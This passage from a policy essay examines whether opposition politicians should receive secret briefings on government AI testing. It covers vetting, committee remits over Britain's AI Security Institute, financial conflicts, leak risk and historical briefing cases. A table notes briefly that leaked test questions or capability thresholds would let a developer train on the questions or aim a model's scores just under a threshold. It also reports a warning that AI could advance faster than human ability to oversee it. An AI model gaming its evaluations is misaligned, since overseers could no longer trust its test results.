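The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *SCC upholds Trudeau-era law that limits MPs freedom of speech* presents Alford's main objection, that MPs need freedom of speech to hold the government to account. Macfarlane, in *The Supreme Court preserves parliamentary privilege, and constitutional coherence*, welcomes the ruling and stresses that the limit is narrow. Both have a point, because the section covers only a few politicians and only what they learn on the committee, but a member who found evidence of lawbreaking there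 could not safely reveal it even in the House of Commons.

### Whether to vet legislators, and who should do it

The case for vetting members is that an election campaign may not reveal a candidate's hidden debts or close contact with someone who works for a foreign intelligence service. Several foreign states would be interested in secret AI programmes, and they would have reason to recruit a member who knew which flaws the testers had missed.

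Hostility to the constitutional order is a more difficult ground for exclusion. It would be strange to give a politician who wanted to overthrow democratic government the names of the informants watching their movement. But this ground usually concerns a party's programme, which voters have seen and, in the AfD's case, supported in large numbers. The agency that makes the finding of extremism also answers to a minister from a rival party.

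Members of Congress need no security clearance, because the executive could otherwise exclude its critics. Vetting carries the same risk in other countries, and officials may also rely on evidence that a candidate can't see or challenge. Having the chamber vote on candidates instead avoids these problems, but it lets the majority reject anyone it finds annoying. The American exemption doesn't prevent exclusion by the Speaker either, and in 2023 Kevin McCarthy kept Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell off the House Intelligence Committee.

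An independent decision-maker could remove some of these faults. Each party could name its own members, and a panel of retired judges could reject a nominee only for a specific security reason. The panel would have to tell the nominee the substance of that reason, and the party could then name someone else. Under this system, Schiff would have kept his seat, because McCarthy's complaint was about his political conduct. Swalwell probably would have too, unless the FBI had evidence it has never made public. Reichinnek would be on the German panel. The AfD would get a seat if it could find a candidate without disqualifying personal ties, but the judges would have to decide whether party membership was itself disqualifying.

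The judges would still depend on the security services for evidence. They could ask for the underlying files and question the officials, but could not easily find out what a service had left out. How the judges were appointed would also matter. In Britain, vetting is due to move to a new agency connected with the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office is also due to house the government's main AI testing body, so a panel that relied on the vetting agency would not be very independent on AI.

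### Can these committees reach AI bodies?

A politician on a secret committee learns little about AI testing if the testers fall outside the committee's remit. The British committee may examine MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, because the 2013 Act names them. It may examine other security work only if a memorandum agreed with the prime minister covers it. The 2013 memorandum lists seven organisations, and ministers added the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, by letter in 2020. Britain's AI Security Institute, created in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is not on the list.

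The institute was part of the science department until Andy Burnham's new government broke up that department in July 2026. The government then said the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that a minister told peers the institute would belong to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the new centre of government.

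The move almost certainly doesn't let the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversee the institute, although the committee already oversees two Cabinet Office units, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat. When the Investment Security Unit, which examines foreign takeovers for security risks, moved from the business department into the National Security Secretariat, the committee still did not get to oversee it. Scrutiny stayed with the Commons committee on business and trade, which, as the Intelligence and Security Committee complained, could not routinely see classified papers.

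The Intelligence and Security Committee maintains that its remit covers all intelligence and security work in government, whether or not the memorandum lists the body concerned. It can cite a promise that ministers made to Parliament during debates on the 2013 Act. But the Act ties the wider remit to the memorandum, so a government that disagreed could refuse to send the committee the institute's papers.

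The committee's remit can be extended without a new law. Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to work with the committee on its remit in July 2025, at its first meeting with a prime minister in more than ten years. By April 2026 the Cabinet Office was reviewing the memorandum, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), and any change needed the agreement of both the prime minister and the committee. Starmer has since left office, but Burnham could add the institute's classified work to the remit by letter, as ministers did for the National Cyber Force.

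The committee can already ask GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, about any joint work with the institute, but only about their share of it. The Act generally bars members from examining current operations unless the prime minister asks them to or officials volunteer information. That limit should not matter much, because a long-running test of commercial models is hard to describe as an operation.

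Ordinary select committees can already examine the institute, mostly in public. In *Guardrails for Growth*, the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade found that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and called for a separate regulator with legal powers (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). MPs reached that conclusion without joining a secret committee. Making all scrutiny of the institute secret would be a loss, particularly since the prime minister can have passages removed from the Intelligence and Security Committee's reports.

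Select committees lack the evidence behind the institute's judgments. In November 2026 Burnham read a group of committee chairs from several parties parts of a letter from the institute. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that the institute believed, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. That is an important warning to give in public, but the prime minister chose the passages, and the chairs could not judge from them how strong the test results were.

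One remedy would be to let a few members of select committees read such papers under supervision. In October 2025, during a debate on a collapsed spying case, Meg Hillier, a Labour committee chair, asked ministers to let the relevant committees see information in a reading room or a private session. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to look at the idea (Parallel Parliament, *Security Update*, 2025). Supervised reading would suit AI testing fairly well, because the papers would stay in a secure building and the committee would not need its own secure computers.

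Canada's committee, NSICOP, may review any department's activity that relates to national security or intelligence, though a minister can block a review of a current operation if the review would harm national security. NSICOP could therefore ask about security tests at Canada's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department. The Australian, German and Dutch committees mainly oversee named agencies or services, so a civilian testing body is likely to fall outside their remits.

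### Technical knowledge and financial interests

Few legislators can tell a good test of an AI model from a poor one. Baroness Brown of Cambridge, the non-party peer on the British committee, is an engineer and a fellow of the Royal Society. A member with her background is more likely to ask how hard the testers tried to get round a model's safeguards. Parties would do well to consider such knowledge when they choose their members. Making it a formal requirement would be risky, because whoever judged competence would have another excuse to turn down a critic.

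Expert staff are a safer option, since they can serve members of every party. The British committee says it needs to hire specialists but has lacked the posts. In 2013 the government agreed to 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024/25 it had cut these to nine posts and £1.425 million, while the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. Jarvis said in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase the committee had requested. The committee's staff have also been Cabinet Office employees, which it regards as a threat to its independence. If the committee gained oversight of the AI Security Institute before that changed, its staff would be investigating part of the department that employs them.

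Politicians with expertise in AI often have financial interests in it too. Rishi Sunak created what became the AI Security Institute when he was prime minister, and probably knows more about it than any other Conservative MP. In October 2025, while still in Parliament, he took advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the pay to charity. He would understand a secret briefing on model tests well, but other developers could reasonably object to his seeing their results.

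Owning shares is a more common problem. If a member of Congress learned that the NSA was about to designate a company's new model, she might guess that the release would be delayed and sell her shares in the company before other investors knew. The STOCK Act of 2012 bans members from trading on secrets they learn in office and makes them report most share trades within 45 days. It still lets them own shares, so even an honest member may be reluctant to support a restriction that would cost her money.

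All members, from government and opposition parties alike, should have to sell their shares in AI developers and chipmakers before they take their seats. On a small committee, this would work better than asking a member to leave whenever her investments come up. The British committee had only two Conservatives in 2025, so one absence would halve the main opposition party's presence. A broad index fund would be acceptable, since no single test result is likely to change its value much. Paid work for a developer should disqualify a member for as long as it lasts, and the party could then send someone else.

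## How likely is a briefed politician to give the secret away?

Governments usually cite the risk of leaks as their reason for briefing only a few politicians. Nobody has a reliable figure for that risk. Most of the leakers investigators have identified were officials, soldiers or contractors, but they are also easier to catch than legislators.

### The case for telling very few people

The strongest argument for narrow briefing is that a secret programme needs engineers, analysts and commanders but can run without opposition politicians. Each extra person who knows the secret adds some risk, so briefing politicians adds avoidable risk even if they are no more careless than anybody else. A leak also cannot be undone, whereas an overseer who is told too little this year can ask for more next year.

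Politicians may also be worse risks than officials. Talking to reporters is part of their job, they can gain votes from what they know, and in Congress nobody vets them. They are hard to punish, too. L. Britt Snider, a former lawyer for the Senate Intelligence Committee, studied the problem for the CIA in 1997. His study, *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, notes that the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor of either chamber. A congressional staffer told him that people treated the secrecy rules like a speed limit on a road with no police.

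Fear of leaks can also stop information from reaching the government. A researcher at a Chinese laboratory who told the CIA about a stolen model would risk prison, and would care how many people in Washington could work out who she was. The CIA's director complained in a declassified presentation to the oversight committees that leaks had reached "unprecedented proportions" and that too many people received sensitive intelligence.

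In June 2002 the head of the US National Security Agency told a closed session of the House and Senate intelligence committees about messages the agency had intercepted the day before the 11 September attacks. CNN reported the messages' wording within hours. Prosecutors charged nobody, and the Senate's ethics committee later dropped an inquiry into one senator, who denied being the source.

### Where known leaks have come from

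Snider interviewed more than 50 people. The intelligence officials among them, who might have been expected to complain about Congress, gave it "high marks" for protecting secrets. They could name only a handful of rather old compromises by members or staff, and none of them thought the problem serious enough to justify sharing less with Congress. The interviews were off the record, so the officials had little reason to flatter anyone, but their answers are almost thirty years old.

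The exceptions tend to involve information that helps one side in a political fight. In 1987 CIA analysts repeatedly briefed a small group of congressmen who wanted sanctions on Toshiba, a Japanese company involved in selling submarine technology to the Soviet Union. Snider records that the most damning details appeared in the press. The leaked Megaspeed briefing of November 2026 also concerned export controls. Briefings on export controls may therefore be among the more likely in AI policy to leak, although the source of the leak is not known in either case.

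Congress and the executive branch have long blamed each other for leaks. In 1985 the CIA's director, William Casey, wrote that the congressional intelligence committees had caused "repeated compromise" of sensitive information (Los Angeles Times, *Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks*). Dave Durenberger, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, held officials in his own party's administration largely responsible (Engelberg, 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). He repeated a Washington rumour that the administration had two hot lines, one to the Kremlin and the other to a pair of newspaper columnists (Los Angeles Times, *Administration Security Leaks Criticized*).

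Durenberger was defending his own committee, but some evidence supported him. The administration had fired two of its own appointees, one at the State Department and one at the Pentagon, for leaking. The opinion article *Plugging the Torrent of Secrets* argues that such officials leaked to win policy arguments inside the government. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a 16-month review by Durenberger's committee, done with the administration's cooperation, found authorised disclosures and leaks "so commonplace as to imperil many sensitive programs".

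A politician can also get the blame for a leak that happened before anyone briefed her. When the Washington Post revealed that President Reagan had approved covert action against Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, a White House aide said the leak proved that Congress could not keep a secret. Time reported that the Senate committee's two leaders, one from each party, had received reporters' questions before the administration briefed their committee. The two leaders accused the administration of setting them up. The Post's editors said they had sources in both Congress and the executive branch.

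Most people prosecuted for leaking secrets worked in or for the executive branch. The first Trump administration prosecuted Reality Winner, Terry Albury, Daniel Hale and Henry Kyle Frese, who had all worked for the armed forces, an agency or a contractor. But prosecutions may understate how often legislators leak. Agencies log who opens and prints a document, which makes their own staff easier to trace, and prosecutors have constitutional reasons to be wary of investigating legislators.

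Prosecutors investigated Congress in 2017 and 2018 after leaks appeared in the press, and obtained phone and text records of two members and 43 staffers, according to Green (2024), in *OIG Report on Trump Justice Department’s Acquisition of Congressional Phone Records*. MPR News' *Trump-era Justice Department subpoenaed congressional staffers, watchdog finds* (2024) reports that the staffers were almost evenly divided between the parties and that the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence of a political motive. The investigation led to one conviction, of James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's security director, for lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Otherwise the subpoenas solved no leak, according to emptywheel's *In Advance of the Kashtastrophe, DOJ IG Raises the Stakes* (2024), a commentator's reading of the inspector general's report. That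 may be because the staffers were innocent or because phone records are a poor way to find a leaker.

### The leaked Iran assessment and the curbs on Congress

In June 2025 the Trump administration used a leak as a reason to tell Congress less. After American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency produced an early assessment within 24 hours. Officials posted it late on a Monday to CAPNET, the system they use to send classified material to Congress. The next afternoon CNN, and then the New York Times, reported that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months, although Trump had said they "obliterated" it.

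The White House decided to post less on CAPNET, and the FBI began an investigation (Axios, *Scoop*, 2025). The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, blamed Democrats, while Chuck Schumer asked what Trump was hiding (Axios, *Leaks are a problem*, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, protested in a letter to Trump that the plan threatened congressional oversight (Krishnamoorthi, 2025).

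The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the leak came from Congress. People at the Pentagon had the assessment first, and neither Axios report identifies the leaker. If the source was an official, restricting Congress's access did nothing to prevent another leak. Republicans use CAPNET too, so the restrictions also affected members whom nobody had accused.

The published details were mostly the assessment's conclusion, which was marked as low-confidence. Iran could have learned something about what the Americans believed had survived the raid, but the most obvious damage was to Trump's account of it. The AI equivalent would be a leaked report that a model the White House had praised had failed its safety tests. An administration could call that a security breach and stop sharing information with the committees, even if the report contained nothing a hacker could use.

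### The leak from Britain's National Security Council

In March 2026 the Spectator magazine reported a disagreement between senior ministers at the National Security Council, which opposition politicians don't normally attend. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had wanted to agree to an American request to use British bases at the start of the war with Iran, but the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, and others had opposed him. Sky News reported that the government had not denied the story, which appeared to be the first leak of the council's secret deliberations since 2019.

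Two such leaks occurred in 2019. One concerned the role of Huawei, a Chinese company, in Britain's 5G phone network. After an inquiry, Theresa May dismissed her defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, who denied being the source. The other concerned British children of Islamic State fighters in Syria.

The government opened an inquiry into the 2026 leak on 17 March. Reuters' *UK investigates leak of information from meeting about US base request* reports that Antonia Romeo, the government's most senior official, announced the inquiry in a letter to an opposition politician and warned that leaks harm relations with Britain's intelligence allies. Allies may well share less after such a leak, but keeping secrets from the opposition would have prevented this one only if a minister or official had leaked it through an opposition contact.

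### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

No figures are available for how many politicians and how many officials have seen a secret, or how many in each group leaked it, so the two groups' leak rates cannot be compared. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes the security rules in detail but gives no count of breaches.

The best official data are agencies' referrals of leaks to the Justice Department. There were 120 referrals in 2017, 88 in 2018 and 71 in 2019, according to The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021). The CIA made more than 64 per cent of the referrals over the longer period that the records cover. But a referral shows only whose information appeared in the press, not who gave it to the reporter. A former CIA official told The Intercept that colleagues broadly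 agreed that the House Intelligence Committee was the main source, but CIA staff could also have been sources. The number of referrals also depends on how willing agencies are to report leaks. In 2017, for example, most of the CIA's referrals concerned leaks from the Obama years.

Counting newspaper articles is no better. According to The Washington Times (2017), a Senate committee's survey of 125 articles from early 2017 found about one leak a day, but it included private statements as well as classified material. Counting articles also misses secrets passed quietly to a foreign government, which may be the most damaging leaks.

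The groups also differ greatly in size. In the 1980s more than 4 million Americans had access to government secrets of some kind, and at least 125,000 could see highly sensitive intelligence, according to the press article *US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*. Congress has 535 voting members. Officials could therefore account for nearly all leaks even if each politician were much more likely to talk than each official.

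### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows when briefing a few politicians makes a leak much more likely. Suppose that each insider has the same probability p of leaking in a year, independently of the others. The chance that none of n insiders leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The probabilities and group sizes below are invented.

If 500 insiders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking within a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39.4 per cent. Briefing eight politicians who are each ten times as likely to leak, at 1 per cent, raises the chance to 44.0 per cent (1 − (0.999^500 × 0.99^8)). If the programme has only 20 insiders, briefing the same eight politicians raises the chance from 2.0 to 9.6 per cent.

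Briefing the politicians adds 4.7 percentage points to the risk of a leak from the large programme and 7.6 to the risk from the small one. The relative changes differ much more, because the large programme's risk rises by about an eighth while the small one becomes almost five times as likely to leak. An agency that has already told hundreds of contractors about a test therefore has a weak case for refusing to tell eight members of Congress. An agency that has told 20 people has a stronger case, especially if it is considering briefing all 100 senators, which would raise the small programme's risk to 64 per cent.

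Much of this depends on the assumption that politicians are ten times as likely to leak as other insiders, and there is no good evidence for that. If they were only as likely to leak as the others, briefing eight of them would raise the small programme's risk only from 2.0 to 2.8 per cent.

The model also leaves out motive. A politician gains little from publishing a test question but might gain a lot from revealing that officials ignored a failed test. Leaks also aren't really independent, because one scandal can make several people talk in the same week. Briefing politicians might even prevent some leaks, since an official who can lawfully raise a concern with a senior opposition member has less need to call a reporter. The model also treats all leaks as equal, whether they reveal that a programme exists or how to break into a hospital.

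### Which AI secrets would do the most damage

The table ranks five kinds of AI secret from most to least damaging if leaked. Model weights are the numbers a developer sets during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Secret | What a leak would allow | How long the damage lasts | What an overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software vulnerabilities | Attackers could break into systems that use the software | Until users install a fix | How many flaws the agency is holding, for how long, and who decides when to tell the software's maker |
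| Location and protection of model weights | A skilled thief could plan how to steal the model | For good, if the theft succeeds | Whether the site has passed an independent break-in test |
| Test questions | A developer could train a model on them and make the result meaningless | Until testers write new questions | How testers chose the questions, and whether a developer could have seen them |
| Capability thresholds | A developer could aim to score just below the line | Until officials move the line | The threshold itself |
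| Existence of a programme | Rivals would know to look for it | For good, but usually slight | The fact that it exists |

The order of the first two is debatable. Criminals could use a leaked vulnerability within hours, whereas probably only a few states could use a data centre's security plan. But although users can patch a vulnerability, nobody can recall a model stolen with the help of a leaked plan. Location alone is rarely much of a secret, because large data centres are visible from the air.

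The existence of a testing programme such as the NSA's benchmark is the least harmful fact about it that a politician could leak, because a published executive order requires the benchmark. The existence of a covert attempt to sabotage a foreign laboratory would be among the most harmful, because the laboratory could start looking for the damage as soon as it learned of the attempt.

An overseer can do most of the job without knowing the three most damaging kinds of secret. A member of Congress who knows that an agency has kept 40 software flaws secret for more than a year can ask why without knowing which programs they affect. Test questions are a partial exception, since summaries can make a poor test look good. A cleared technical adviser could examine a sample, preferably of questions the testers have stopped using.

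Thresholds are the hardest case because an overseer needs to know the threshold itself. A politician could also reveal one in a sentence, whereas few people could recite a set of test questions from memory. The damage would be limited, though, because officials could change the threshold, and a developer would still have to work out how to stay below it.

### Phones and offices as targets

A politician can expose a secret without meaning to. In October 2024 the press reported that Chinese hackers inside American telephone networks had targeted phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance. Both men were then in opposition, and Vance was a serving senator. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to target opposition politicians, who may soon run the government and often have less protection than its current members.

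Congress used to be careless with paper documents as well. A 1986 study found that nobody in the Senate knew how many classified documents senators kept in their offices, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The Senate created a security office the following year. Its rules now forbid staff to keep Top Secret material in senators' personal offices or to discuss anything above Secret there, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rules also ban classified conversations on ordinary phone lines.

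These rules protect documents and rooms better than they protect what a politician remembers. A senator can leave her phone outside the secure room, read a test report and then talk about it over dinner with the phone on the table. A hacker who controls the phone can then listen in. Training may help, and so may a habit of never discussing a briefing outside the room, but both depend on the politician.

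### What secure handling costs in understanding

The main drawback of a supervised reading room is the time it takes to use. Snider found that Congress read very little of the finished intelligence it received. In 1996 the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the defence secretary for failing to act on warnings before a bombing killed 19 American airmen in Saudi Arabia, then learned that his own committee had received the same reports and done nothing. A member is even less likely to finish a long technical report on an AI model if she has to cross the Capitol to read it alone.

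Limits on staff make this worse. According to the Congressional Research Service, each member of the House may have only two cleared aides, and neither may see "sensitive compartmented information", a category that covers much of the intelligence about sources and methods. If the NSA put its test results in that category, a representative's own AI adviser could not read them. The representative would have to rely on committee staff, and only the chair, who belongs to the majority, can request clearances for them.

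Oral briefings leave no paper for anyone to steal, but they lose detail. In October 1993 a CIA analyst briefed senators on Haiti from a carefully worded statement. Senators kept arriving, so he had to recap four or five times, more briefly each time. By the end "all nuance had disappeared", according to an observer whom Snider quotes. The ban on notes in Gang of Four briefings makes lost detail harder to recover.

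Fear of leaks can also distort a briefing. Before the Senate voted on the Gulf War, its intelligence committee heard almost daily accounts of Iraq's military strength and a prediction that the war would last at least six months. Several senators voted against the war largely for that reason, but the ground fighting ended within days. A former intelligence official suggested that briefers had left out how badly trained some Iraqi troops were, in case a leak showed which troops were easiest to attack. A former committee staffer thought the agencies hadn't known. The committee had also heard almost nothing about American forces. A briefing on a Chinese model's hacking ability could mislead senators in the same way if it omitted American defences.

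Logging who sees a document limits members' understanding the least of any safeguard, because it takes nothing out of the briefing. The Senate Intelligence Committee already keeps a written record of which classified material it has passed to which senator. A log may discourage leaks by making leakers easier to trace. But it creates a list of suspects, and members may avoid reading a document if doing so could lead prosecutors to seek their phone records. The Justice Department's inspector general warned that seeking such records solely because of what a person had seen, and when, risks at least "the appearance of inappropriate interference" in oversight, the ABA Journal reports. Each chamber's security office could hold its own log, and prosecutors could be required to show other evidence against a person before using it.

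## Does a secret briefing help the opposition or silence it?

An opposition politician who knows what the government knows can catch its mistakes, and when she supports the government, the public has some reason to believe her. But a secret briefing can leave her knowing that something is wrong and unable to tell the public what it is, while ministers assure voters that they have kept the opposition informed. Political scientists have studied both effects, mostly in research on war and surveillance.

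### Why a rival's support is worth having

The main theory of how an informed opposition affects what other people believe comes from research on international crises. Kenneth Schultz sets it out in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001). A government threatening war has reason to bluff, and its foreign rival can't see how willing it is to fight, so the rival doubts its threats. An opposition party knows a good deal about the government's position and wants to replace the government. If a war looks likely to go badly, the party gains by opposing it in public, which exposes the bluff. Schultz calls this the restraining effect. If a war looks winnable with few losses, the party gains by supporting the threat, so that the government can't take all the credit. The rival then takes the threat more seriously, because a party that hopes to win the next election has little reason to help the government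 bluff. Schultz calls this the confirmatory effect.

Schultz tested the theory on roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. By his estimate, a state that became a democracy was a third to a half less likely to start a crisis, and states threatened by a democracy were about 30 per cent less likely to respond with military action. These figures compare democracies with other states, so they can't show whether briefing an opposition makes a difference. His historical cases are slightly more relevant, because in four British crises, including Suez in 1956, ministers expected public dissent from the opposition to make it hard to threaten force convincingly.

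The same reasoning works for any claim that voters can't check, such as a minister's assurance that a secret programme is safe. Suppose voters think the programme is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the minister would call it safe in either case. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an opposition leader who has seen the evidence would back him 80 per cent of the time if the programme is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. If she backs him, voters should raise their estimate that it is safe from 50 to 80 per cent, which is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). If she opposes him, they should lower it to 20 per cent. The estimate should stay at 50 per cent if she hasn't seen the evidence, because she is then equally likely to back him whether or not the programme is safe, or if she has seen it but isn't allowed to comment.

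Both of Schultz's effects depend on an opposition that knows the facts and can talk about them. A secret briefing gives the opposition the facts but restricts what it can say about them. Baum and Potter add in *War and Democratic Constraint* that voters hear about a leader's mistakes only if the opposition is strong enough to expose them and the media are robust enough to spread the news.

An opposition party that can't speak publicly may still be able to put pressure on the government. Schultz assumed that an opposition party could not itself prevent a war, but in a later formal model, *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, the party uses some political resources it controls to push the government towards a different policy. A party with a majority in Congress is in roughly this position, since it can refuse to fund a secret programme without publicly explaining why.

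### Secrets that come out later, and overseers who depend on officials

One possible solution is to let the government keep its secret for now but let the public judge it later. *A Boom with Review* (Colaresi, 2012) found that democracies were more likely to win international disputes if they had freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislators with powers to investigate, and a free press. The idea is that citizens will tolerate a secret more readily if they expect to learn about it eventually, and that leaders who expect exposure have a reason to behave well.

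The finding is a correlation, and such countries may differ from other democracies in many ways that help them win. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, observes in a review of Colaresi's later book that oversight bodies mostly look at surveillance of a state's own citizens and rarely at foreign policy. That makes it hard to see how their work would help win a dispute abroad. According to a later research note, *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis*, there was no evidence yet that these democracies can keep more information secret during a crisis.

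Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), is more pessimistic about oversight in general. He argues that entrusting secrets to a few legislators moves the risk of abuse without removing it. The executive controls the information and has the least reason to share it with likely critics. A secret committee must also forbid its members to publish on their own, so it has to settle disagreements by a rule such as majority vote. If the president's party has the majority, it can hide a scandal, and if the other party does, it may reveal or withhold secrets for its own advantage. Citizens can't see which is happening, so Sagar thinks they have no good reason to trust the committee.

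Sagar doesn't expect later disclosure to solve this either. Officials can destroy documents, as they did in the Iran-Contra affair, and each new administration decides what to declassify. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he writes in a later book of the executive's "stranglehold" over national security information and doubts that lawmakers will take the lead in uncovering what a president chooses to conceal.

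This argument is strongest when an overseer knows only what officials choose to tell her, and weaker when AI developers brief the opposition directly.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Soon after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept, without court warrants, communications between people in the United States and suspected members of al-Qaeda abroad. Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. Officials first briefed him on the programme on 17 July that year, his staff told UPI (2005).

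Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day and kept a copy in a secure place. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard (Media Matters, 2006). The reporter James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a timeline by EFF, a digital rights group.

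The letter became public in December 2005, after the New York Times revealed the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness", The Washington Times (2005) reported. In the statement, printed in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, Roberts argued that a senator had legislative remedies and that Rockefeller had voiced support for the programme. Cheney later suggested that Rockefeller wrote the letter only to protect himself, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

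Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have kept writing, or tried to restrict the programme through the secret part of an intelligence bill. General Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, recalled that no member of Congress at any of the briefings had suggested stopping it. But Rockefeller could hardly seek a vote from colleagues who didn't know the programme existed. The Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, estimated that 13 of the committee's 15 members had probably learned of it from the newspaper (*Reid Statement on Administration Consultation on Secret Surveillance Program*, 2005).

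Even after the story broke, the remedies achieved little. *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote* (2006) says Roberts used a procedural manoeuvre to prevent a vote on an investigation. In March the committee rejected Rockefeller's proposal, according to *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today* (2006). The White House did not agree to brief both full intelligence committees until May 2006. Jane Harman was the senior Democrat on the House committee, and her office (2006) said that Hayden had been ready to brief the whole committee the previous December but the White House chief of staff had refused.

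Bush used the briefings to defend the programme, saying in a radio address that officials had briefed leaders in Congress more than a dozen times. Shrader reported in *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* that some of the Democrats involved had to explain that hearing about the programme was not the same as approving it. Bush thus got something that looked like Schultz's confirmatory effect from people who had not been free to disagree in public.

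When the programme did change, in 2004, it was because of lawyers in the Justice Department. A single lawyer there, John Yoo, had written the original legal analysis. His successors found that it described some of the activities inaccurately, and in March the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify those activities. The White House called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting about the dispute but invited nobody from the Justice Department. The White House counsel said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to let the programme continue. Rockefeller and two other Democrats who were there denied this.

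Bush renewed the programme without Comey's approval. After Comey and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, Bush modified some activities and ended others within a week. The lawyers had read the documents, could discuss them with each other, and could withhold a signature that the president wanted. Rockefeller had none of these advantages. Secrecy was also a weak reason to deny him a lawyer, because Hayden had described the programme to 80 or 90 people at the NSA when it began.

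### What the CIA told Nancy Pelosi

In August 2002 CIA officers repeatedly waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner they believed to be a senior figure in al-Qaeda. They strapped him down and poured water over his covered face, so that he felt he was drowning. On 4 September the agency briefed Porter Goss, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, and Nancy Pelosi, the committee's senior Democrat.

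In 2009 the two disagreed publicly about what they had heard. Pelosi, by then Speaker, said the briefers had told them that waterboarding was legal but that the CIA was not using it. Goss said he had understood what the agency was doing, and the CIA's records described a briefing on techniques that officers had already used. But those records contained errors. Bob Graham, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, kept detailed notebooks, which showed that three of the four briefings the CIA had listed for him never happened. The agency accepted his correction.

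The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the interrogations, released in 2014, cast further doubt on the official record. It found that members at the September 2002 briefing had questioned whether the techniques would be legal if other countries used them, and that CIA officers had cut this from their account of the meeting. Pelosi has no document of her own that could settle what the briefers said.

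Pelosi could have objected at the briefing or written to the CIA's director, but she could not lawfully tell the public. By then the CIA had already used waterboarding. Harman, who succeeded her on the committee, wrote to the CIA's general counsel in February 2003. She asked whether the president had approved the methods as a matter of policy and urged the agency to keep its videotapes of the interrogations. He replied without answering her question, and the CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005. Neither the briefings nor her letter seems to have changed the programme.

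### John Healey and the Afghan data breach

In February 2022 a British defence official mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The Ministry of Defence discovered the mistake in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. On 1 September the High Court granted an injunction that banned anyone who knew about the breach from revealing it or the injunction's existence.

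On 12 December a Conservative defence minister, James Heappey, briefed John Healey, Labour's shadow defence secretary. Healey later told the House of Commons that he received the injunction at the start of the meeting. The order covered everyone who knew of it, so it bound Healey as soon as he was briefed. If he had spoken about the breach outside Parliament, he could have gone to prison for contempt of court. Parliamentary privilege would probably have protected a speech in the Commons, but ministers believed the Taliban might kill people on the list, and Healey had no independent way to judge that danger.

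There is no public sign that the briefing changed government policy. In the spring of 2024 ministers set up a secret scheme, costing hundreds of millions of pounds, to bring the Afghans most at risk to Britain, and Parliament could not debate it. Healey could not discuss it with the colleagues who would soon have to fund it. By his account, other members of the next Labour cabinet learned of all this only when they took office in July.

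Journalists who knew of the breach could at least have their own lawyers fight the injunction in closed hearings. They persuaded a High Court judge to lift it in May 2024, but the Court of Appeal overruled him. Healey became defence secretary after Labour won the election, and in January 2025 he ordered a review by a retired official, who concluded that appearing on the list was unlikely in itself to make someone a target. The injunction ended on 15 July 2025. Healey had known about the problem from his briefing before he became a minister, but he still took a year in office to end the secrecy.

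### Pierre Poilievre's refusal

In May 2023 David Johnston, whom the Canadian government had appointed to look into foreign interference, invited opposition leaders to obtain security clearances and read the secret evidence behind his report. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused because he thought that reading it would stop him from criticising the government freely. Yves-François Blanchet, the leader of the Bloc Québécois, called the offer a trap.

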